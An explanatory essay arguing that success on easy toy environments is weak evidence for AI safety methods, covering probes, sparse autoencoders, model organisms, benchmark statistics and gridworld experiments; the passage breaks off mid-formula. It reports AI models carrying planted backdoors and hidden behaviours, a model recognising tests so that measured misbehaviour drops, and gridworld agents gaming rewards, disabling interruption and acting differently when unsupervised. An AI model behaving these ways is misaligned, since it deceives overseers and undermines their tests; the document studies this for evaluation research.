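# How easy tasks inflate confidence in safety methods tested only on toy environments

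## What is a toy environment, and why are safety methods tested on one?

A toy environment is a small artificial task, dataset or model that researchers build so that they know the right answer in advance and can run experiments cheaply. Many methods for making artificial intelligence safe are first tested on one, and some are never tested on anything else. A good score there can overstate how well a method works. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined a popular kind of detector for harmful requests to chatbots, which reads the numbers inside a language model while the model processes the request. The detector was right more than 98% of the time on test questions from the same collections as its training examples. They then tried a technique familiar from old spam filters, which counts words and short phrases and uses nothing from inside the model. It was right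 84% to 100% of the time, and mostly above 95%.

The word counter's result makes the 98% much weaker evidence that the detector had found some representation of harm inside the model. The detector also missed more than half of the harmful questions from other collections. Those questions are out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different source or of a different kind than the method was fitted on. The word counter is a trivial baseline, a simple method that lacks the claimed insight. Other examples are a constant answer, a plain prompt or a network with random weights.

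### Safety methods in brief

A safety method is any technique for detecting, preventing or explaining unwanted behaviour in an AI system. For example, a filter can detect requests for bomb recipes, and extra training can prevent a chatbot from answering them. Explaining the behaviour means finding out which internal computation made the model refuse or comply, and this is by far the hardest of the three to check.

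The detector in the opening example is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. Wang and colleagues fed a model harmful and harmless questions, recorded the activations at the end of each question, and fitted a standard classifier to tell the two groups apart. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural network internals, traces probes back to work on language, where people used them to test whether activations carry grammatical information such as parts of speech.

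A probe needs someone to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features, which people can hopefully interpret. Given a vector of activations $h$, the SAE computes a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the original as $h \approx Dz$, where each column of the matrix $D$ is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises

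$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. If the SAE works, one entry of $z$ might be active when the text is about dogs and inactive otherwise. But the formula doesn't measure whether a feature means anything to a person, so a low training loss doesn't show that the SAE has worked.

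Researchers also test safety methods on model organisms, which are language models deliberately trained to show a chosen behaviour, called the planted behaviour, so that researchers can test methods for finding or removing it. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for animals that are harder to study. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known experiment from 2024 in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024.

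*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 model organisms that cover 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They serve as a testbed for alignment auditing, the practice of investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Black-box auditing methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. For instance, an auditor can write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which sometimes reveals behaviour that a direct question does not. White-box methods, such as probes and SAEs, also read or change the model's internals. An auditor might record how activations differ between honest and dishonest answers, add that difference to the activations during a new conversation, and see whether the replies change.

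### What the toys look like

The oldest toy environments in AI safety are miniature worlds for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error from rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed a suite of them in which a careless agent would come to harm that a clever one could foresee. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a suite of grids no larger than ten cells by ten, each posing one safety problem, such as whether an agent will disable its own off-switch to reach a goal. *HASARD* (2025) is a more elaborate successor that uses three-dimensional scenes from the video game Doom instead of grids.

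Small image datasets play a similar role in research on classifiers. The usual one is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Leike and colleagues list it among the datasets that sped up machine learning, and they hoped to create something comparable for safety.

Synthetic data goes a step further because researchers write the rules that generate it. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 features whose directions the researchers chose, then checks how many of those directions an SAE recovers. Earlier such experiments often had fewer than ten features, all independent of one another.

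Short question sets are also toy environments, although their plain English makes them look less like toys. Wang and colleagues took published lists of harmful requests, paired them with lists of ordinary instructions or trivia questions, and held back a fifth of each mixture for testing. These sets are toys because each question stands alone and the right answer ("harmful" or "harmless") follows from which list the question came from.

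The AuditBench models are toys because their planted behaviour is artificial and the experimenters know what it is. They are still many times larger than most published toys. The main set starts from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

### The case for using them

The strongest reason to test a method on a toy environment is that the right answers are known. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so nobody can directly measure what share of them a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found. Researchers use indirect scores instead, and then have to check whether those scores reflect an SAE's true quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks three such scores on synthetic data, where the true quality is known, on the ground that no other kind of model allows this comparison. Barez and colleagues also list toy models with known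 mechanisms as one way to give their field the shared standards it lacks.

The gridworlds supply known answers through a hidden score. The agent learns from a visible reward, while the experimenters grade it with the hidden score, which also counts safety. On one board, a box stands between the agent and its goal, and the quickest route pushes the box into a corner, from which the agent cannot move it back. Only the hidden score deducts points for leaving the box there. Leike and colleagues point out that outside toy environments, the hidden score exists only implicitly, in what the designer wanted.

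Toy environments also save money and time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can train an SAE on 200 million synthetic samples in 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end chip, which makes it practical to change one assumption at a time and rerun the experiment. *HASARD* makes a similar case for researchers with small budgets, arguing that simplified physics and graphics can still capture roughly what matters in a more complex system. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that machine learning traditionally relied on repeated controlled experiments at the scale researchers cared about, which few people can run with the largest models.

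Toy environments also help researchers find bugs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends first testing a new algorithm in an environment so simple that the designer is highly confident of the outcome. To test memory, one might build a small grid where the agent must remember that pressing a button unlocks a reward. If the agent fails there, something is wrong with the algorithm or the code, and it is better to learn this before an expensive run.

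The last reason is specific to safety. Some of the dangers that worry people most, such as a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal once deployed, had not turned up naturally when researchers began looking for ways to catch them. A model that was good at this would also be hard to catch. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post from the AI company Anthropic, argued for starting with models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, so that they know the deception is there. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives a related reason in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post. The team ultimately wants to handle future models, which it cannot study yet, so it works on what it calls proxy tasks with current models.

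The 2023 proposal was to begin with "spoonfeeding", which meant explicitly prompting or training a model to misbehave, and then to withdraw that help step by step. The first step would show only that a model is capable of the behaviour, while the last would show the behaviour arising even under training designed to discourage it. One reader immediately objected under the post that what matters is what a model does with no spoonfeeding at all, and that experiments with any amount of it "aren't very informative." That seems right about how likely such models are to arise by themselves. The objection has less force against using spoonfed models to test a detector, because the test requires examples of the behaviour. It does not settle whether a planted behaviour is as hard to detect as a natural one.

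Leike and colleagues make another argument for toy environments that is easy to over-read. They describe their gridworlds as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a tiny board is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated world. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reason the same way about SAEs, which rest on the assumption that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. They built their synthetic data to satisfy that assumption, so an SAE that fails on it has little chance of working on a real language model. Neither argument gives any reason to think that a method that passes will work elsewhere.

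### From the toy to the real setting

People who report a success on a toy usually want to say something about elsewhere, though. Spelled out, the reasoning goes:

1. The method succeeded on the toy.
2. The toy resembles the real setting in the respects that the method's success depends on.
3. So the method will succeed in the real setting.

This is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that the premises of such an argument support its conclusion to widely varying degrees but never guarantee it. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had been seen to do. He guessed that it might share morphine's other effects, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that the drug, meperidine, relieved pain effectively. In 1785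 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons, as the Earth does, and concluded that it was not unreasonable to think them inhabited.

Reid listed more similarities than Schaumann did, but he had no reason to think that moons and orbits have much to do with life. By contrast, an effect peculiar to morphine is at least a plausible sign that a drug acts on the body as morphine does, and nobody gave meperidine to patients based on the mouse results alone.

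Toy environments mislead mostly because researchers often do not know which similarities to real use matter. Lists of harmful questions resemble real traffic in containing harmful questions, but they may also have quirks of phrasing that real traffic lacks, and a detector can rely on those quirks without anyone noticing. DeepMind's team describes a similar problem with a hypothetical lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a strategic liar.

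The premise is also often unstated. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) observe in *How to train your model organism* that experiments on model organisms assume the organisms represent deployed models well enough for the findings to apply to them. Most of the earlier projects they reviewed had reported whether the planted behaviour took hold, but few had measured whether the training had damaged the model's ordinary conversation or left detectable traces in its activations. Any such damage makes the toy less like its target.

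It is hard to say in general how often researchers choose a toy environment too simple for their claim, but a count exists for one neighbouring field. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and judged that 12 trained and tested their agents in contrived or overly simple environments. Another 15 had made some effort towards realism, and 39 were realistic enough. The problem is common in that field, though most of the papers avoided it. The proportions may differ in AI safety.

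### Three meanings of "scale"

People who doubt results from toy environments tend to ask whether a method will "work at scale". Scale here means the setting the claim is meant to cover, which can differ from the toy environment in capability, difficulty or realism.

A safety method that works on a small model may not work on a larger, more capable one. *Position* (2025) argues that small open models can effectively stand in for large proprietary ones in developing safety measures, and that the law should require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small version trained on the same data. A concern with this approach is that some dangers depend on capability. For example, a model too weak to keep a secret is a poor test of methods for finding secrets.

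A task's difficulty can change while the model stays the same size. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in models and found that the models often disclosed them when asked. They then trained the models further not to disclose the behaviours, which made the auditor's search harder even though the base model and the behaviour to find were the same.

Realism is how closely a test matches the circumstances in which a model is used. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington policy institute, warns that short tests may miss what happens when a model has long-term goals, repeated interactions, conflicting instructions or tools. A model can also notice that a test is unrealistic. DeepMind's team report that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misbehaviour dropped to 0% because the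 model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

Evidence that a safety method works on more capable models is not automatically evidence that it works in more realistic settings. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against failures such as deception and flattery. They then checked the results on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in audits lasting several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original. The larger models provide evidence about capability, and the longer conversations provide evidence about realism.

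Difficulty and realism are separate properties of a toy environment. A real person could type any of the questions in the harmful-question lists, yet counting words sorts them almost perfectly, which leaves very little headroom (the gap between the best trivial baseline's score and the best possible score). The synthetic activations of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso contain no language, only random directions switched on and off by a formula, yet none of the SAE designs tested on them came close to a perfect score. A toy can also be both artificial and easy, as when a model organism reveals its secret the first time it is asked directly. Other toys are too hard. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that designers of simulated worlds may unintentionally build one that is too easy or one that is impossible, and on an impossible task a good method and a useless one both fail.

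## Why is success on an easy task weak evidence?

When a task is easy enough, methods that would fail in the real setting also pass it. Good methods are then only slightly more likely to pass than bad ones, so by Bayes' theorem, a pass should raise a reader's confidence in the method only slightly.

### How far a pass should move belief

Suppose researchers have built a lie detector for language models. It has passed a test on a small model, and they claim that it will also work on far more capable ones. Call that claim $W$. By Bayes' theorem, its probability after the pass is

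$$P(W \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(\text{pass})} .$$

The same formula holds for the opposite claim, $\neg W$. Dividing one by the other cancels $P(\text{pass})$ and leaves

$$\frac{P(W \mid \text{pass})}{P(\neg W \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\neg W)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid W)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \neg W)} .$$

After a test, the odds that a claim is true equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of the result if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false. Doctors interpret diagnostic tests the same way, where the claim is that the patient has a disease, as Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019) explain in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*.

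In an illustrative example, a reader gives the detector a 30% chance of working on capable models before the test, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If 95% of working detectors pass an easy test, but 85% of the others do too, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. A pass then raises the odds to 0.48 and the probability to about 32%. If 70% of working detectors pass a harder test, but only 10% of the others do, the ratio is 7, and a pass raises the odds to 3 and the probability to 75%.

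| Illustrative figures | Easy test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate if the detector works on capable models | 95% | 70% |
| Pass rate if it does not | 85% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.12 | 7 |
| Belief after a pass, starting from 30% | 32% | 75% |
| Belief after a failure, starting from 30% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

*Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough medical scale on which a ratio between 1 and 2 means a minimal increase in the likelihood of disease, and a ratio between 5 and 10 means a moderate increase.

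In the bottom row of the table, failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.15 on the easy test and 0.30/0.90 on the harder one, both equal to one third. The exact match is a coincidence, but failing an easy test can be quite good evidence that a method is bad, even though bad methods rarely fail it. This fits Leike and colleagues' view that their gridworlds are minimal safety checks.

Many easy passes could make up for one hard pass if the tests were independent. Eighteen easy passes with a likelihood ratio of 1.12 each would multiply to about 7.7, compared with 7 for one hard pass. But toy tasks in the same paper often share a format or a data source, and a detector that relies on some quirk of that source will pass all of them. Passes after the first few therefore add very little evidence.

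Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of chatbots. Suppose a chatbot gives no harmful reply to 520 hostile prompts, and we want to know whether its true rate of harmful replies is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. The chance of a clean record is 59% at the worse rate and 77% at the better one, so the likelihood ratio is only 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would still put 44% on the worse rate. If the candidate rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 instead, the same record cuts the odds of the worse rate by a factor of nearly 14. A perfect score can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on how often a bad system would have achieved it.

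The pass rate among methods without the claimed insight is usually the hardest number to find. Kaur gives the example of an attack procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and also against 90% of safe ones, so its results give no information about whether a model is safe. For safety methods, a trivial baseline provides a quick first estimate of the pass rate. When a word counter nearly matches a probe, as it did for Wang, Wei and colleagues, the rate is clearly not close to zero. But one baseline shows only that such methods can pass, not how often they do.

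### Ceiling effects

Designers of school exams have long dealt with a similar problem. If every pupil gets a question right, the question does nothing to separate them. Item response theory, the standard statistical treatment, estimates the ability of each test taker together with the properties of each question. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version in which the probability of a correct answer is

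$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}} ,$$

where $\theta$ is the taker's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Their test takers are language models. The same model can describe safety methods, with toy tasks as the questions.

How much does one answer narrow down the taker's ability? A small increase in ability raises $P$ at the rate $aP(1-P)$. Against that signal stands the randomness of a single pass or fail, whose variance is $P(1-P)$. The information in the answer is the squared signal divided by the variance:

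$$I = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2 P(1-P) .$$

The information a task gives about the taker's ability is $a^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the taker's chance of passing and $a$ is how sharply the task separates stronger takers from weaker ones. This is largest when the taker passes half the time, where it equals $0.25a^2$. When the taker passes 98% of the time, it is $0.0196a^2$, about one thirteenth as much. It would therefore take nearly 1,300 of these easy tasks to measure ability as precisely as 100 tasks that the taker passes half the time. The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the taker passes 2% of the time is just as uninformative.

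In item response theory, the likelihood ratio also depends on difficulty. Let a working method have ability 1 and a useless one ability −1, with $a = 1$. On a task of difficulty −4, the working method passes 99% of the time and the useless one 95%, a ratio of 1.04. On a task of difficulty 0, they pass 73% and 27% of the time, a ratio of 2.7.

How informative a task is depends on the gap between its difficulty and the ability of whatever is being tested, so no task is easy or hard in itself. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a language model improving over a training run and found that the most informative questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end. Likewise, a toy environment that once separated good safety methods from bad ones can stop doing so as the methods improve, even if the environment stays the same.

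Many models already score near the maximum on some safety benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) examined six benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 out of 1. On HarmBench, a set of 400 direct requests for harmful help, 19 did. No model scored that high on the three benchmarks with the most questions.

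Scores near the ceiling still carry some information. Spagliardi and colleagues could separate the 67 top models by which questions each had failed, and models that scored 0.957 and 0.999 differed by nearly five units of estimated ability. But on 1,000 dialogues those scores mean 43 failures and one failure, and an ability estimate that depends on a single failure is bound to be unreliable. The one-thirteenth figure also assumes that the difficulty of each question is known exactly. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that calculated information fell to almost nothing for many questions at the extremes of ability, and that allowing for uncertainty about difficulty largely prevented this drop.

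### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing* (2026), the philosopher Deborah Mayo builds an account of evidence on a similar idea. On this account, data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would probably have done worse on the test if it were false. A test that meets the second condition is severe. In the lie-detector example, only the harder test is severe, because a false claim has a 90% chance of failing it and a 15% chance of failing the easy one.

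How severe a test is depends partly on the claim being tested. In Mayo's example, someone samples the temperature of a body of water 100 times and gets an average of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true average exceeds 150 passes with a severity of 0.98, because if the true average were 150 or lower, the sample average would almost always have been below 152. With the same readings, the claim that it exceeds 151 has a severity of 0.84, and the claim that it exceeds 153 has a severity of only 0.16. Similarly, a high score on a toy task may severely test the claim that a detector beats guessing on those questions, but barely test the claim that it can catch a more capable model in a lie.

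*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) makes this a rule for designing tests. It treats the claim that an algorithm predicts what its makers intended as a hypothesis to try to disprove, and it requires a test that an algorithm predicting something else would probably fail.

Severity differs from the likelihood ratio, and Mayo criticises statisticians who rely on the ratio alone. One objection is that a high ratio may only reflect a poor choice of rival hypothesis. Seeing a single white swan favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black" by an infinite ratio, since the second claim makes the observation impossible, yet one swan hardly tests the 90% figure. Safety researchers can easily make the same mistake. A probe's 98% accuracy is overwhelming evidence against random guessing, but hardly anyone believed the probe was guessing. A more worrying rival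 is that it responds to vocabulary. The lie-detector calculation avoids the error because $\neg W$ covers every way the detector could fail on capable models, but it requires someone to estimate an average pass rate across all those ways of failing.

*Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) sets out a weakest version of the requirement, which it presumes Bayesians and their critics both accept. Under this version, agreement between data and a claim is no evidence for the claim if the test would probably have produced that agreement even if the claim were false. Success on an easy toy task fails to meet even this version, because the method would probably have succeeded whether or not the claim about it was true.

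### A constant answer that beats real models

A task can also become easy through the way researchers score it. *R-Judge* (2024) is a benchmark of whether language models can recognise safety risks in records of what AI agents did, an agent here being a model that acts through tools such as email or a web browser. The model reads each record and judges it safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches):

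$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Now imagine a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply the share of records that are unsafe, $\pi$. Its score is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi} .$$

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates this score for the current release of R-Judge, in which 301 of 571 records are unsafe ($\pi = 0.527$). A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. On a test set that was 90% unsafe, the same program would score 0.95.

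This happens because F1 does not directly count safe records correctly judged safe. Balanced accuracy does, because it averages accuracy on unsafe records and accuracy on safe records. Always answering "unsafe" scores 1 on the unsafe records and 0 on the safe ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 whatever the proportion of unsafe records.

Two of the real models show how much this matters. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records, the best result, yet its F1 was 0.702, barely above the constant answer. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B cleared only 4% of them, so it labelled nearly everything unsafe. Its balanced accuracy of 0.52 implies an F1 of about 0.7 as well. The two models are therefore about equal on F1, the headline score, even though o3-mini's balanced accuracy is far higher, at 0.76.

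Statisticians had described this problem with F1 at least ten years before R-Judge appeared, and giving the same answer every time is about the simplest baseline there is.

### Four agent-safety benchmarks, rerun

The R-Judge calculation was part of a wider audit. Wang, Han and colleagues asked whether a developer choosing a model could treat one agent-safety score as a substitute for another. They reran four benchmarks with the official code and scoring on up to 22 models that nine organisations had released in 2024 and 2025:

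- R-Judge, with all 571 records;
- InjecAgent, with 300 cases in which an attacker has hidden instructions in the material that an agent reads;
- AgentHarm, with 44 harmful tasks that take several steps;
- AgentDojo, with 100 cases that also involve hidden instructions, in a simulated workplace chat.

Only five models have AgentDojo results, so the main comparison covers the other three benchmarks and the 18 models with results on each.

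The models ranked quite differently on the three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest model on AgentHarm and close to the bottom on InjecAgent. Some disagreement is natural, since refusing a harmful task and resisting a hidden instruction are different skills. But AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so incompetence can improve a model's safety score. That may partly explain the result for such a small model.

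The audit also showed how small samples can mislead. The first seven models seemed to face a trade-off, since those that were good at clearing safe records in R-Judge tended to do badly on AgentHarm. The rank correlation was −0.64, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. With 18 models it was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Another correlation, between clearing safe records and scores on a general knowledge test, fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. Many toy experiments compare even fewer systems than the audit's early samples included.

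Small test sets also make comparisons between two methods unreliable. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimated the probability that the top method in a paper was not really better than the runner-up. That probability was above 5% for more than 86% of the image-classification papers at a large 2023 conference, and above 30% for 58% of them.

The audit also ran into a ceiling. To check AgentHarm against an outside measure, Wang, Han and colleagues tested whether the models would answer forbidden questions wrapped in a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals. With one well-known role-play jailbreak, 11 of the 22 models refused everything, and the correlation with AgentHarm was +0.50 after adjusting for general knowledge. When results were averaged over three jailbreaks, no model was at the ceiling, and the correlation rose to +0.72. The easy test had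 probably obscured part of a real relationship, because each of the two added jailbreaks gave a higher correlation by itself (+0.70 and +0.62), without the noise reduction that comes from averaging.

### Choosing favourable tasks

The calculations so far assume that someone chose the task before knowing whether the method would pass. In practice, a method's inventors usually choose the tasks on which they present it. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) observes that comparisons in papers introducing a new method usually aim to show that it is superior, and concludes that readers should regard them as biased. It contrasts them with neutral studies, in which people who know all the methods equally well set out only to compare them.

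*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how bad the bias can get. Its authors, who maintain a large public collection of datasets, invented a deliberately poor method for comparing time series (measurements taken over time, such as heartbeats). They reported its results on 20 datasets from the collection, and it beat the standard baseline on every one. The results were true, but the authors had picked 20 datasets where the method happened to do well.

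Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can flatter a method. They ran 13 forecasting methods on a broad set of standard datasets, then looked for subsets that made each method look good. With four datasets, a typical number for papers in that field, an author could present any one of six methods as the best and any one of ten as among the top three. Going from three datasets to six cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, but even with six, ten of the 13 methods could still make the top three.

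These examples come from forecasting and time series, and nobody seems to have made the same measurement for AI safety methods. The arithmetic carries over all the same. Return to the harder test, which 70% of working detectors pass and 10% of the others. Suppose the researchers try several independent tasks of that kind and publish one success. The event that needs a probability is now "the detector passed at least one of $k$ tasks", and the likelihood ratio becomes

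$$\frac{1 - 0.3^k}{1 - 0.9^k} .$$

| Tasks tried | Likelihood ratio of one published success | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 75% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 20 | 1.14 | 33% |

After 20 tries, a success on the harder test is about as strong evidence as a success on the easy one. This can happen without dishonesty. A researcher might build a toy environment, find that the method fails on it, decide that the environment was badly designed, and build another. The researcher has then made two tries but may well remember only one.

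Mayo's other objection to likelihood ratios is that they take no account of how researchers arrived at the data or the hypothesis. Mayo is right about a ratio that treats the published task as the only one. As the table shows, a Bayesian can allow for the selection by calculating the probability of what actually happened, including the unreported tries, but a reader rarely knows $k$. *The UCR Time Series Archive* points out that an outsider has essentially no way to tell whether researchers chose their datasets fairly, before seeing any results, or afterwards to make the method look good.

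## What did gridworlds, digit images and simulated robots show?

Outsiders can rarely tell how researchers picked a toy environment, but they can examine the environment. For the older ones in AI safety, they can usually name the feature that made the task easy. Researchers have since tried most of the methods on something harder, so outsiders can also see which results held up.

### Nine small boards

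Leike and colleagues built nine gridworlds. In five of them, including the one with the box in the corner, the visible reward leaves out something that the hidden score counts. On a racetrack, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so moving back and forth over one tile earns as many points as finishing laps. In a garden, the agent earns points for every tomato that looks watered, and putting a bucket over its head makes them all look watered. In another, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. The last has a corridor where the agent is halted half the time unless it first detours to press a button that disables the interruption.

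On the other four boards, the reward and the hidden score are identical, and the tasks are hard for other reasons. On one, a lake of lava shifts by one cell between training and testing. On another, the agent is on an island and must stay out of the water even while it is still learning.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on these boards. Both learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score. They took the shortcut when the supervisor was away, moved back and forth on the racetrack, pushed the box into the corner and wore the bucket. A2C also learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored it. When the lava moved, their average returns were −78.5 and −72.5, on a board where reaching the goal gives a reward of 50. Both reached the goal on the island, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

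These failures are unsurprising because neither agent had a mechanism for avoiding them. Standard agents left a lot of room for improvement on these boards, but a trivial fix could achieve most of it. A programmer who knows the hidden score can penalize the agent ten points for cornering a box, and it will stop doing so. Leike and colleagues warn that fitting an agent to their hidden scores in this way would not be progress.

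One objection to such gridworlds is that a task as simple as "go to the goal and leave the button alone" tests ordinary reinforcement learning and hardly tests safety. Anyone can predict the outcome from the map, and the grid contains no person whose wishes the agent must work out. Better graphics would not help much, because a three-dimensional game with the score printed on the screen can have an equally simple solution.

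Gridworlds can be defended as minimal safety checks, but a method that relies on detailed human feedback may have nothing to work with in a gridworld where the only actions are four moves. What a failure means therefore depends on what the method needs, though the objection still seems right about passes. Leike and colleagues conceded part of this, writing that their gridworlds overlook every problem that arises from the complexity of challenging tasks.

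### Side effects in a larger world

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much bigger test of whether agents avoid damage that nobody told them to avoid. Its world runs on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many live neighbours it has. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, while a hidden score measures how much it disturbs fragile green patterns nearby. According to the paper, existing penalties for side effects needed more research before anyone could apply them to worlds this large and changeable.

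One of those penalties was attainable utility preservation (AUP), which had already worked in small gridworlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted it to SafeLife. AUP changes the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ to

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right| .$$

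Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $Q_i(s,a)$ is how much of an auxiliary reward the agent could still collect after taking the action, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The formula therefore penalizes any action that changes the agent's ability to collect the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. Breaking a vase brings a large penalty if some auxiliary reward depends on the vase, while moving a crate that the agent can move back brings a small one.

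In the gridworlds, the auxiliary rewards were random numbers assigned to states. SafeLife has too many states for that (billions), so Turner and colleagues had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a small network to compress each observation into one number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. They did not design this reward to relate to green patterns.

The experiments compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no penalty for side effects, and with a naive method that penalizes the agent for every cell that differs from its starting value.

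| SafeLife task | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | Naive penalty, relative to AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns | About equal | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

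The naive penalty, a trivial baseline that counts changed cells, prevented more damage than AUP on two of the first three tasks. Those three worlds are static, so the agent causes nearly every change and the count comes close to measuring the damage. In the fourth world, cells change by themselves, and the agent with the naive penalty wandered erratically. Side effects are therefore easy to penalise when the world is static, as most gridworlds are.

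The results suggest that a designer doesn't need to list everything worth protecting. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes the agent less able to achieve many different goals, so preserving its ability to pursue almost any one of them protects the rest. But the auxiliary goal can't be completely arbitrary. When they replaced the trained network with a random weighting of the screen's pixels, AUP did little to reduce side effects on the static tasks, though it still cut them by 48% in the changing world.

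Some findings from the gridworlds did not hold in SafeLife. In one small gridworld, AUP needed about five auxiliary rewards, and adding more made the agent safer. In SafeLife, one was enough and more than two worked poorly, for reasons Turner and colleagues could not explain.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The agents were tested on the same eight layouts they trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of layouts. On the first task, the same default settings reduced side effects to 28% of PPO's in one set of runs but only to just over half in a second set.

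### A simple penalty for simulated robots

The island board tests safe exploration, which means avoiding accidents while the agent is still learning. This is often stated as a constrained problem, in which the agent should maximise its expected reward $J_r$ while keeping its expected cost $J_c$, such as the number of time steps spent touching something dangerous, below a limit $d$.

The textbook way to handle a constraint is a Lagrangian penalty. The agent maximises

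$$J_r - \lambda (J_c - d) ,$$

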